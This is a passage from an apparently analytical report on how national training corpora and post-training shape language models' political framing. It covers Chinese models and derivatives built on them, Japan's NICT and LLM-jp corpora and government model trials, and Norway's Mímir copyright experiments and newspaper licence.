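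Tam found that the partisan direction was still present after post-training, and that artificially strengthening this direction could bring back partisan text. This supports the view that post-training hides what the corpus taught rather than removing it. However, Tam studied only one small model and derived the direction from its post-trained version, so the scores of the version before post-training do not reliably measure partisanship.

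Tam's examples also suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. The original model had no single political position and imitated whichever kind of writer the sentence suggested. A corpus may determine which kinds of writer a model can imitate and how readily, while post-training selects the one that users normally encounter. A model trained on only one political side's writing would give the developer much less to select from.

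### Official framing in models built on Chinese ones

Developers outside China who adapt a Chinese model may inherit the effects of its post-training as well as those of its corpus. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese framing. The China Media Project is a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the report.

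The researchers distinguish "hard propaganda", short answers that repeat official slogans, from "soft propaganda", which looks like an ordinary answer but selects and arranges the facts to suit the government. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for instance, would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, but when asked in English about China's international reputation, it put all the criticism under one heading, between sentences giving China's response.

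Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, built a model on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model gave the allegations alongside Chinese government denials. In one answer it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the answer acknowledged Japan's control. When the Chinese name was added, the answer was that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

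NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a DeepSeek model and was similarly uneven. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but replied with official slogans when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's". NurAI's makers had evidently changed the answers to some questions without changing the model's underlying tendencies.

This unevenness helps explain why removing refusals does not remove framing. A refusal is a single behaviour, usually recognisable from the first few words, so a developer can train a model to stop. Framing is spread across the choice of facts, their order and the words that describe them. When the researchers asked DeepSeek how many children had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and praised the government's swift response. That answer contains no refusal,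 so a version of the model that never refuses could give the same one, and if the corpus contained no death toll, it would have no figure to give. The China Media Project found official framing in versions of DeepSeek that outside developers had "uncensored".

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals in one Chinese model family fell from 25% to zero over three generations while answers moved closer to the official narrative. Refusal counts also leave out replies that avoid the question without refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

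The China Media Project's tests are qualitative. The researchers judged the answers themselves and asked a question three times when they doubted the first reply. The tests show that official framing occurs, but not how often or whether it comes from pretraining. Abeja's model probably learned during Qwen's post-training to name Alibaba Cloud as its developer, and it may have learned to support the Chinese government then too.

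One comparison in the report suggests post-training matters a great deal. The researchers found almost no official framing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero but some of the highest levels in DeepSeek-R1-0528. Both started from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, so the difference must come mainly from what DeepSeek did afterwards. R1-Zero learned mostly from rewards for correct solutions to problems such as mathematics, without sample answers on politics. If the pretraining corpus had a strong official slant, R1-Zero's answers should have shown some of it.

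The researchers also got a Qwen model to list rules for discussing China, such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. This is weaker evidence, because they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, including a mention of its "fine-tuning knowledge". The model might have produced plausible rules to fit that opening even if Alibaba had taught it none.

### Comparing models from different countries

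Larger comparisons show better how common these differences are, but they have the same difficulty establishing what causes them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* covers 19 models from 2024 and 3,991 political figures. The researchers asked each model to describe a person, without mentioning politics. In a new conversation, they gave the model its own description and asked how favourably it portrayed the person. They repeated this in up to six languages.

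In one study, Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Teuken, a German model meant to reflect European values, differed from the others in French and Spanish. The comparison between China and the United States changes the language, the corpus and the company at once. The study also found clear differences among American models, and between Chinese models for the domestic market and those for users abroad. Companies in the same country can draw on much the same web pages, so their later choices probably explain part of these differences.

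*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tries to separate the causes. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, up to about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

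Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, a model should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models also came much closer to the American ones. Pan and Xu conclude that differences in training data cannot explain the whole gap, and that companies are probably restricting answers to comply with regulations.

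This argument works well against the idea that Chinese models merely reflect what people write in Chinese, but less well against the idea that the corpus was deliberately filtered. A company that follows China's data standards removes forbidden content in every language, so its model would lack that information in English too. Filtering would also affect sensitive subjects more than harmless ones, as the researchers found. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish a cause.

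Results also depend on the type of test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models landed in the same left-wing, libertarian quarter of a political quiz, which leaves little room for national differences. Such quizzes usually require the model to agree or disagree. Tam argues that this forces a model that would give both sides in an open answer to choose one, and its choice may be weak evidence of how it normally responds.

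Comparing each model with its own version from before post-training, which many companies release, better isolates the developer's later choices. *Whose Norms?* (2026) does this for situations in which cultural norms conflict with personal preferences. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put the person's preferences first, while it moved DeepSeek and a model from the French company Mistral towards the cultural norm. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions, so the company mattered more than the country in this case. The same comparison on questions about Xinjiang or Taiwan would show how much official framing is present before post-training.

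### What a curator can control

A curator has the firmest control over what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of open-weight models, tested this by filtering text about potentially dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The filtered models were as capable as others in general but knew little about that subject. The study reports that they still knew little about it after as many as 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the knowledge. That training used 300 million tokens, equivalent to half a million documents of 600 tokens each.

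Gaps in political knowledge may be easier to fill than gaps in advanced biology, which involves many connected facts and methods. A model could learn the date and death toll of a protest from far fewer documents, though a later developer would still have to notice the gap and find reliable text about the event. A model with web access can also look up the event when it answers. The Chinese model Kimi-K2-Thinking gave official answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy without internet access, but more balanced ones on its company's website, where it could search foreign sources. Colville and colleagues think web access probably explains the difference, although the company had also trained the online version further.

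Some apparent refusals also come from gaps in what the model knows. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that a model sometimes says it does not know the politician it is asked about.

Control over default framing is weaker, and it probably lasts longest on subjects that later developers ignore. Companies write many sample answers about prominent subjects such as abortion and immigration, where a few thousand well-chosen examples could be enough to replace the account in a national corpus. They write few about a border dispute in the 1920s or the reputation of a minor national poet, so the corpus's account of those subjects may reach users almost unchanged.

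A curator has the least control over refusals and tone. The company that does the post-training decides whether a model should refuse, give both sides or take a position, and it can write these choices down, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus did in a charter. Refusals may also come from outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China and found that the service provider's filter did some of the blocking. The same model can also follow different rules in different languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites research in which Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A government that wants to control this behaviour has to influence the company or the provider, since they make these decisions however well the corpus is curated.

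## Japan's public corpora and the aim of fidelity to Japanese culture

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, July 2026) directs ministries to promote "trustworthy AI based on Japan's culture and customs" and to work to expand high-quality Japanese-language data, including by using existing collections. The government supplies text, funds developers and buys their models, but the plan does not list text that must be included in or excluded from training.

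### What the plan requires

The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 under a law on AI passed that year, and the government intends to revise it about once a year. The sentence on culture applies to the Cabinet Office, as the lead, and to the Digital Agency and the ministries for communications, education and the economy. A headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet monitors progress. The government promises suitable benchmarks in the plan but sets none for culture. The sentence on culture places no duty on companies, so Japanese developers can ignore it. A ministry could probably satisfy it by funding one dataset.

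The plan does not define "culture", which could cover bathing etiquette, deference to older colleagues or the government's account of the Second World War. The Digital Agency instead wants models that respect Japan's "culture and values", and the national communications institute, NICT, wants fidelity to "culture and identity". The choice of term matters because questions about deference, unlike those about etiquette, don't usually have a right answer.

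The plan is more concrete about the supply of data. Ministries are to put government data into machine-readable form. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law will also let organisations pass on personal data without consent for AI development that counts as compiling statistics.

### The Senkaku answer and other reasons

Officials often justify a domestic model by pointing to foreign models' answers. For example, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025) reports that Itsunori Onodera, then policy chief of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek whether the Senkaku Islands were Japanese territory. DeepSeek's answer was that the islands, which Japan controls and China claims, were "an inherent territory of China". A government source told the newspaper of fears that foreign models are trained on data that Japan would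 find unacceptable.

The answer shows that one Chinese model took China's side, but it is weak evidence that Japan needs a new corpus. The company may have taught the model this answer in post-training to comply with China's rules, and a Japanese developer could probably correct it with a few sample dialogues. A better argument for starting from scratch is that developers won't correct answers to questions they don't think to check. Abeja's Qwen-based model, for example, changed its answer about these islands when the question included their Chinese name.

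NICT researchers worry more about the quantity of English. Ohtake (2024) warned in *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発* that foreign models could drown out Japan's claims, culture and identity, and Ohtake (2025) wrote in *Research and development of large language models* of a risk to the country's "cultural uniqueness". Japanese text makes up only 1.4% of FineWeb and FineWeb2, a widely used pair of web corpora, according to Kurohashi (2025) in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*. This scarcity helps explain why models are weaker in Japanese, but it does not by itself show that their values are foreign.

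Several of the 2024 arguments have little to do with values. Ohtake feared that licence fees paid abroad would turn Japan into a digital "serf" and that foreign suppliers might suddenly stop selling. A domestic model's stories about Japanese culture might also help companies with branding and negotiations. NICT asked one of its own models to list the risks of foreign ones and reported that the answer included lost cultural identity and weaker political influence. NICT's request assumed that there were risks, so the answer is hardly independent support.

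### From 38 billion web pages to 22.9 terabytes

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which belongs to Japan's communications ministry, has crawled the web for more than 15 years, collecting about 20 million mainly Japanese pages a day. By September 2024 it had 66 billion pages, which it estimated held about five times as much Japanese text as Common Crawl.

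To choose training text from these pages, NICT had several dozen workers spend months labelling 15,000 pages, containing 2.75 million sentences, as needed or not needed. It then used the labels to train BERT, a type of small language model often used to sort text. According to NICT's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発*, the institute applied this classifier to 38.1 billion pages and removed duplicates, leaving 22.9 terabytes, or 3.8 trillion tokens by NICT's count.

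Averaged over all the pages, including those that the filter dropped completely, very little text survived:

22.9 trillion bytes ÷ 38.1 billion pages ≈ 600 bytes per page

A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, so this is about 200 characters, or a short paragraph. NICT later made a 44.3-terabyte set from 70 billion pages, or about 630 bytes per page. The second set is therefore larger mainly because NICT started with more pages, not because it relaxed the filter.

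NICT describes the text it wanted as text that seems useful for training a language model, and Ohtake calls it "decent" text. Only about 2% of web text met this standard, which excluded advertising, estimated by Ohtake at five times that amount. NICT's published accounts do not include the detailed filtering criteria, the workers' instructions, or an explanation of how NICT settled disagreements. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an angry blog post about a prime minister's visit to a war shrine would qualify.

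NICT's stated approach to offensive text differs from China's. Ohtake argued against simply deleting all discriminatory language, because a model trained without any could not recognise it. In 2024 the institute still planned to add steps to detect harmful content and personal information.

The choice of filter greatly affects how much text is kept. For its first trial model in 2023, NICT extracted 350 gigabytes from 40 billion pages, according to a Cabinet Office document. The later method produced about 65 times as much text from slightly fewer pages. Limited computing power may explain part of the difference, since NICT's priority in 2023 was to complete a training run.

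A quality filter can also change which topics appear in a model's training data. In *大規模言語モデル開発における日本語Web文書のフィルタリング手法の検証*, Enomoto, Tolmachev and colleagues compared ways of filtering Japanese web text. They found that filtering sharply reduced the share of certain topics and that strong filtering did not always improve performance. In *日本語LLMの事前学習データの品質・構成が性能に与える影響*, Takahashi, Kurauchi and colleagues found that favouring pages with high educational value improved general knowledge but lowered the overall score. Removing only the worst pages and sampling the rest at random worked well. This approach might also suit a curator who wants a broad picture of Japan, because it keeps more of the ordinary writing that a strict filter discards. Both teams judged the filters by task performance, so the effect on a model's opinions remains unknown.

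### Models that use NICT's text

NICT's own large model has 208 billion parameters. The institute trained it from scratch on 12 terabytes of Japanese text, drawn from its web data and from synthetic text supplied by Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. If the tokens are about as long as in the 22.9-terabyte set, this is about 2 trillion tokens:

3.8 trillion × (12 ÷ 22.9) ≈ 2.0 trillion

*世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, a one-page project summary from NICT, describes the model as faithful to Japanese culture and identity but reports no test of this. The description seems to be based on the language and origin of the training text.

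The training data for the PLaMo-3-NICT models, which Preferred Networks developed jointly with NICT, is much less Japanese. The models have 2, 8 or 31 billion parameters. The company made one 31-billion version by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* gives the larger model's data mixture as 44% English, 31% Japanese, 15% computer code and 10% other text. It also lists public datasets from foreign developers such as Nvidia. The company does not give NICT's share, which could be up to 31% if NICT supplied only Japanese text.

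Preferred Networks has turned the joint research into commercial products. It began selling PLaMo 3.0 Prime in June 2026 and PLaMo 3.1 Prime in October (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら*, 2026). PLaMo 3.0 Prime refused to answer a question about improper conduct, while PLaMo 3.1 Prime explained what was wrong with the question's premise. This change probably came from post-training rather than the corpus.

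NICT (2026) is also contributing its language resources to joint safety research with SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer. Sharing makes sense because good Japanese text is scarce. But if several companies train on the same filtered pages, a few dozen workers' judgments about which text is "needed" will influence all their models.

### An open corpus that is mostly English

The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, leads LLM-jp, which began in 2023 as a study group of 30 language researchers and had more than 2,800 participants by July 2026. LLM-jp publishes its models, data, tools and failed attempts. NICT, by contrast, shares data with Japanese companies through joint research, and Ohtake questioned whether open release was wise, since domestic data and models could flow abroad.

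For LLM-jp-4, released in April 2026, NII collected 19.5 trillion tokens. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* lists about 17.8 trillion in English, 850 billion in Chinese and Korean, 700 billion in Japanese and 200 billion of computer code. The team ran experiments to set the data mixture, then used about 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 1.2 trillion for "mid-training", a later stage that combines the same corpus with synthetic text. The two stages add up to roughly the 12 trillion tokens that NII advertises. If the team used each Japanese token once, Japanese made up only about 7% of the pretraining data.

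| Training data | Total size | Japanese share | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICT's 208-billion-parameter model | 12 terabytes, perhaps 2 trillion tokens | All or nearly all | NICT, with data shared through joint research |
| Larger model behind PLaMo-3-NICT 31B | 3 trillion tokens | 31% | Outsiders can see only the listed public datasets |
| LLM-jp-4 | 19.5 trillion tokens collected, about 12 trillion used | 3.6% of the collection | Chosen to be accessible to third parties |

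The corpus that outsiders can inspect is overwhelmingly English, and the most Japanese corpus is largely closed. A researcher studying how official text affects a Japanese model would have to start with LLM-jp.

Public bodies supplied some of NII's Japanese training text. NII used documents from the government and the Diet, Japan's parliament. The National Diet Library provided a list of web addresses from its archiving project, which mostly covers public institutions. The national language institute contributed a web corpus. According to Asahara's *whole-NWJC*, that corpus dates from 2012 to 2015 and is available through joint research. NII's release does not break down the 700 billion Japanese tokens by source, so the share from public bodies is unclear.

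Kurohashi, NII's director, also described negotiations for text that is harder to get. The library had scans of 300,000 government publications, or 13.7 billion tokens, and the national literature institute had 0.9 billion tokens of classical material. NII was also negotiating with a textbook publisher. The first two collections would add only 2% to the Japanese text, although the classics are the closest material here to culture in the traditional sense. For them to have much influence on the model, the team would have to repeat them or weight them more heavily. In 2026 Kurohashi was still calling for payments and opt-outs that would make more cultural and academic material available.

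### What synthetic text does to a national corpus

The LLM-jp team used existing language models to write varied Japanese text because far less text is available in Japanese than in English, according to an earlier project summary. The data for NICT's large model also includes synthetic text, as does LLM-jp-4's mid-training. For post-training, ABCI, the public computing service used for the project, reports 5.4 billion tokens of sample answers synthesised from about 1.3 million instructions. These accounts do not name the models that wrote the text, so they do not show how much of it came from foreign models.

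If a developer asked an American model to write 100,000 Japanese conversations about office life, one might involve an employee who doesn't want to go drinking with the boss. The model might write a refusal that is grammatical but much blunter than most Japanese employees would dare to use, followed by advice on setting boundaries. The whole conversation would still be counted as Japanese text, and a new model trained on it would learn it as an example of how people in Japan behave. Generating more conversations this way would further reduce the share of real ones in the training data.

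The fidelity of synthetic text to Japanese culture depends on how the text is generated as well as which model generates it. If a foreign model turns a Japanese museum's page into questions and answers, most of the facts still come from the museum, although the model determines the questions. Both the facts and the attitudes come from the model when it generates text without a source. The risk of introducing foreign attitudes is small for mathematics and greater for advice, etiquette or history.

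Synthetic text may also have more influence than its volume suggests. It did in experiments by Tice and colleagues, even when it appeared late in training. LLM-jp-4's mid-training is the last tenth of its training run.

Using a domestic model to generate text reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a model such as PLaMo was trained on more English than Japanese. It would help if developers recorded which model generated each document and with what instructions. Preferred Networks' licence treats any model trained on PLaMo's output as a derivative and requires it to include "PLaMo" in its name. The purpose is presumably commercial, but a similar label on synthetic documents would let an auditor separate Japanese writing from imitations of it.

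### Who writes the Japanese web?

A web crawl records what people publish online, which is a poor sample of what a nation thinks. NICT estimates that there is about five times as much advertising as decent text online. Companies and frequent bloggers write far more than people who rarely go online, many of them elderly. People also write more about what annoys them than about what they take for granted. A custom that everyone follows, such as taking off one's shoes at the door, may hardly appear outside guides for foreigners.

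Filtering could again put minorities at a disadvantage. NICT planned a stricter check that pages are in Japanese, which might discard text in Ainu or the Ryukyuan languages, even though these are part of Japan's culture. The library's web addresses have a different bias, towards the institutions that run the websites.

There are good reasons to use the web as one source among several. Every corpus over-represents somebody. Books favour people who find publishers, and parliamentary records favour politicians. A crawl of 70 billion pages at least contains many conflicting opinions, and nothing in NICT's description suggests that it selected pages by politics. But these reasons don't justify calling the result faithful to a national identity, because NICT filtered the pages for their usefulness in training.

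NICT now also uses the web as a standard for judging other models. It is developing a testing platform with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet, and the communications ministry has requested about 46 billion yen for it in the 2027 financial year. One component compares a model's output with large numbers of web pages. It detected a foreign model's contradiction of the folk tale of Momotaro, in which a dog joins the hero on an expedition to an island of ogres. Agreement among web pages is a reasonable guide for a well-known story, but on wartime history it may only identify the most widely repeated view. The platform also checks whether opinions are balanced and generates training data to correct the faults it finds. The Japanese web could therefore influence a model's post-training as well as its pretraining.

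Ohtake recognised the danger of a single authority and proposed in 2024 that several "justice-oriented" AIs argue with one another and that humans decide, since automatically deleting doubtful information could turn into careless control of speech. That proposal fits poorly with a single model faithful to a single identity.

### Tests of knowledge and of official positions

NII has tested what its models know about Japanese culture. Kurohashi (2026), in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, reports scores on a multiple-choice version of a 200-question set. One question asks about manners in a hot spring, and the correct answer is to keep hair and towels out of the water.

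| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3.1 (8x13B) | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 34.1% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 46.9% |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 55.2% |

The new Japanese models scored highest, but the scores reflect more than cultural knowledge. Random guessing on four-option questions, such as the hot-spring question, would score 25%, so the older Japanese model's 0.5% almost certainly means that it failed to answer in the required form. The models also differ in size and training method, so the table does not isolate the effect of Japanese text. It does not measure values either, since a model can correctly answer questions about hot-spring rules without valuing politeness.

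Fluency tests have the same limitation. LLM-jp-4's two models scored 7.54 and 7.82 on a Japanese conversation test, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the scores were generated by GPT-5.4, another American model.

The project's safety data bear more directly on values. In July 2026 the team added 300 questions on regionally sensitive subjects, with recommended answers for post-training. One question is whether Takeshima is Japanese. South Korea controls these islets, which it calls Dokdo, and Japan claims them. The recommended answer gives the Japanese government's position, then notes that South Korea claims the islets and has guards there, and then sets out both arguments in detail. Because the team chose this balance deliberately, we can learn little about the crawl from a model trained to reproduce it.

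The Digital Agency has a stronger interest in the official position because it runs GENAI, an AI platform for about 180,000 government employees. In December 2025 it invited Japanese developers to offer models. Applicants had to explain how they kept pirated text out of their training data and complied with copyright and privacy law. According to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), each model then had to answer 50 questions in a live online session. Each company got different questions and first saw them during the test.

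One of the eight categories covered Japan's values, view of history, historical facts and official government positions. The published example question is about the significance of the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the character of Japan's modernisation. An answer could be accurate whether it discussed industry and schools or the colonisation of Hokkaido, and the agency has not explained how it would score either.

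Its stated aim was to see whether models could explain Japan's history and official positions correctly, which they can do without agreeing with those positions. LLM-jp's answer on Takeshima would seem to pass. A similar answer about the Senkaku Islands would be more awkward, because the Japanese government denies that there is any territorial dispute over them. A model that described both sides would meet NII's standard of balance but depart from the official position by implying that a dispute exists. The Basic Plan's phrase about culture and customs does not settle which answer officials should prefer.

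None of these tests compares the values of Japanese and foreign models. Researchers could ask both kinds of model the questions from an existing survey of Japanese adults and see which gave answers closer to the public's. To find out what the corpus contributed, they would also need two otherwise identical models, one trained on NICT's pages and the other on Japanese text from an ordinary web crawl.

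### The GENAI trials

The Digital Agency chose models from five companies. Its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes blind tests of three of them between September and November 2026: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Officials see answers from different models in random order, without the models' names, and pick the one they prefer. The foreign models on GENAI include Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026).

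The agency promised to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026, but none had appeared by early December. It plans to use the findings when it decides which models to buy starting in the 2027 financial year. As eWEEK pointed out, preferences do not show which model is more accurate, and the agency had not published the number of participants or the mix of tasks.

The agency gives cultural values as a reason for wanting domestic models, but the trials are also badly suited to detecting them. An official comparing two summaries of a meeting will probably choose the clearer one. Even on a question about history, the official might prefer an answer for its facts, its politeness or its agreement with government policy. Civil servants are not a representative sample of the public either.

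The results will also reveal little about NICT's corpus, because the blind tests use PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Preferred Networks built the later versions, 3.0 and 3.1, on its joint research with the institute.

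## Norway's national library as curator and model builder

Norway has given the National Library of Norway the job of building both a national corpus and national models. Legal deposit laws require publishers to give the library copies of what they publish. Brygfjeld, who advises the library on AI, writes in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that it has digitised nearly all books published in the country and large parts of its printed newspapers. The library therefore already held most of the text it wanted, but had no right to train public models on the recent texts.

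Norwegian has two official written forms. Most people use Bokmål, and a minority use Nynorsk, which is based on rural dialects. The government also wants models for the Sámi languages, which are spoken by the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia.

### The Mímir experiments

In November 2023, Norway's rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their work in training generative AI. On 8 December the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the library to investigate how valuable copyright-protected text was for training Norwegian models and, depending on the results, to consider a payment scheme. NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024) reproduces the assignment, which does not mention values or culture.

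The library carried out the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and they had six months to finish it. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes two main corpora. The "base" corpus had 40.1 billion words and left out restricted material. The "extended" corpus added copyrighted newspapers and books, for a total of 82.1 billion words.

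The team trained four core models, each with 7 billion parameters. Two started from scratch, one on each corpus. The other two were "warm-started", meaning that the team continued pretraining an existing model, Mistral 7B from France. All four went through 64,000 training steps of about 2.5 million words each:

64,000 × 2.5 million = 160 billion words

The base models were therefore trained on about four passes through their corpus, and the extended models on about two. Some of the extended corpus's advantage may come from containing twice as much unique text, regardless of who owned the rights to it.

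To find out which material helped, the team took the base model it had trained from scratch and trained it for another 10,000 steps on each of nine sets of copyrighted text. The table shows the average change in test scores from the base model for the sets highlighted in the project's summary.

| Copyrighted text added | Words in the set | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, from the start (extended model) | 42.0 billion | +6.73% |
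| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain. Adding nonfiction books more than doubled the amount of text but raised the score by only another 0.15 percentage points.

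Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied but gave it the worst grammar and punctuation scores. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for very long sentences with few full stops, a style that a punctuation test counts as a mistake. The small size of the fiction set may also have hurt the results. The team repeated each set to reach the same volume, so the model trained on the fiction more than five times but on the newspapers only about twice.

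The experiment also lacked a control for longer training. The 17 models were the four core models, the nine with added text and four versions trained to follow instructions. None was a base model trained for 10,000 extra steps on its own corpus, so some of each gain may come from longer training. The differences between newspapers, nonfiction and fiction are more reliable than the difference between each and the base model.

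Copyrighted text made much less difference to the warm-started models. The gap between the model trained with it and the one trained without it was very small, and the team had not tested whether the gap was statistically significant. This matters because the library later warm-started its public models too.

### Performance, bias and values

The team used 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills: sentiment analysis, fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian language, summarisation, translation, and variation and readability. Sentiment analysis only tests whether a model can tell a positive review from a negative one, not the model's own attitudes.

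Only one skill, fairness and truthfulness, touches on values. It covers both discrimination, for instance by gender or ethnicity, and factual accuracy, so a combined score could rise because a model became more accurate even as it became more prejudiced. The project's results also conflict. Its ranking puts the warm-started base model first on this skill and the warm-started extended model joint last, but the accompanying text says the extended model leads. The two may add up scores differently. The results are poor evidence that training on newspapers and books makes a model fairer.

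None of the nine skills covers a model's position on contested questions such as oil drilling, immigration or EU membership. If training on the newspapers had made a model's answers more hostile to the EU, its Mímir score would not have changed. The team warned that a lack of good tests for creative writing could bias the results towards commercially valuable tasks.

Rights holders followed the project through meetings and could influence it "to some extent", as Brygfjeld acknowledges. They were therefore involved in producing the evidence for their own compensation, and had an interest in a finding that their text was valuable. There is no sign that they distorted the results, which were unflattering to novelists.

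Policy documents have since repeated the finding in simpler form. Helsedirektoratet's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025), a page from Norway's health directorate, states that models trained on protected Norwegian text "achieve better quality". That is a fair reason to pay for newspapers if the aim is better Norwegian prose and summaries. But the government also wants models that reflect Norwegian culture, which requires different evidence. Researchers could get some of it with little work by putting questions from a Norwegian opinion survey to the nine Mímir models with added text, which differ only in the last stage of training.

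### A permanent task with a budget

The culture ministry had already begun to expand the library's role by giving it an extra 3 million kroner, partly so that AI would develop from Norwegian language and content (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, 2024). In the 2025 budget, parliament asked the library to supply language models for use in Norwegian society. It allocated 20 million kroner to the library and another 20 million for time on the supercomputers of Sigma2, the national computing provider. According to the ministry's *Tildelingsbrev 2025*, a letter to the Language Council, training the models was meant to support long-term language policy.

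The ministry's funding letter for 2026, *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, 2026), continues the library's 20 million kroner and adds 45 million (about $4.5 million) to pay for newspapers, so more than two-thirds of this money goes to rights holders.

### The agreement with rights holders

On 19 December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which collects and distributes copyright fees in Norway. The English version is titled *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*. According to its introduction, Mímir established the "substantial value" of protected text. The introduction also describes models that "shall reflect Norwegian experience and knowledge production", a phrase the contract does not define or provide a test for.

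The two halves of the phrase, knowledge and experience, refer to different texts. Newspapers, universities and public agencies produce knowledge as their work and publish much of it. A trawler crew or a family of asylum seekers also has Norwegian experience, but it mostly enters a corpus when a journalist or official writes it down.

The contract covers only the text of newspapers, although the 23 organisations that Kopinor represents in it include authors, translators and composers. It leaves out pictures, magazines, weeklies and the specialised press. A model trained on this material could therefore learn about a hospital reform from a daily newspaper without seeing the account in a nursing journal. Edited journalism has the advantage that reporters check facts and editors answer for errors, but it also concentrates on conflict, crime and politics, and relies heavily on people with press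 offices.

Recent news is missing as well. Kopinor and the National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* both describe the permitted content as more than one year old. On its licence page, the National Library counts the year back from the release of each model, so the cutoff moves forward over time. The contract allows text from publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could be misread as allowing only articles less than a year old. The original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), has the same ambiguity.

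In practice the gap is longer. The first models have a newspaper cutoff of 1 January 2025 (National Library of Norway, *borealis 1b*). The library used the same date for a model it released in August 2026, so that model has no newspaper coverage of the September 2025 parliamentary election. The delay will hardly affect how a model describes the welfare state, but it could matter a lot for how it describes a new party or a minister who has just resigned. Government web pages have no such delay, so a developer who combined this year's government pages with last year's newspapers would give a model the official account of recent events without the journalists' account. The library avoided this by giving its whole corpus the same cutoff.

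Publishers can withdraw their works from future training. They can also send the library a list, updated every three months, of articles to remove because of privacy, defamation, copyright or "other reasons deemed relevant by the rightsholders". The library must delete everything on the list. This is sensible for a story that a court has found libellous, but a publisher could also use it to remove an embarrassing campaign from twenty years ago. The library must record the deletions and show them to rights holders on request, but the contract doesn't require it to show them to the public.

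The library may renegotiate or leave the agreement if large withdrawals mean the remaining text is no longer representative in volume, language, genre and time period. These criteria do not include political leaning, region or ownership, so the remaining newspapers could still meet all four if a socialist daily pulled out.

Of the factors that could skew the corpus, payment probably matters least. The library pays a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum each year and itself chooses which publications to use, so it saves nothing by leaving out an expensive title. The fee also gives publishers a reason to stay, whereas they lose no payment by opting out of an ordinary web crawl.

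### The model licence

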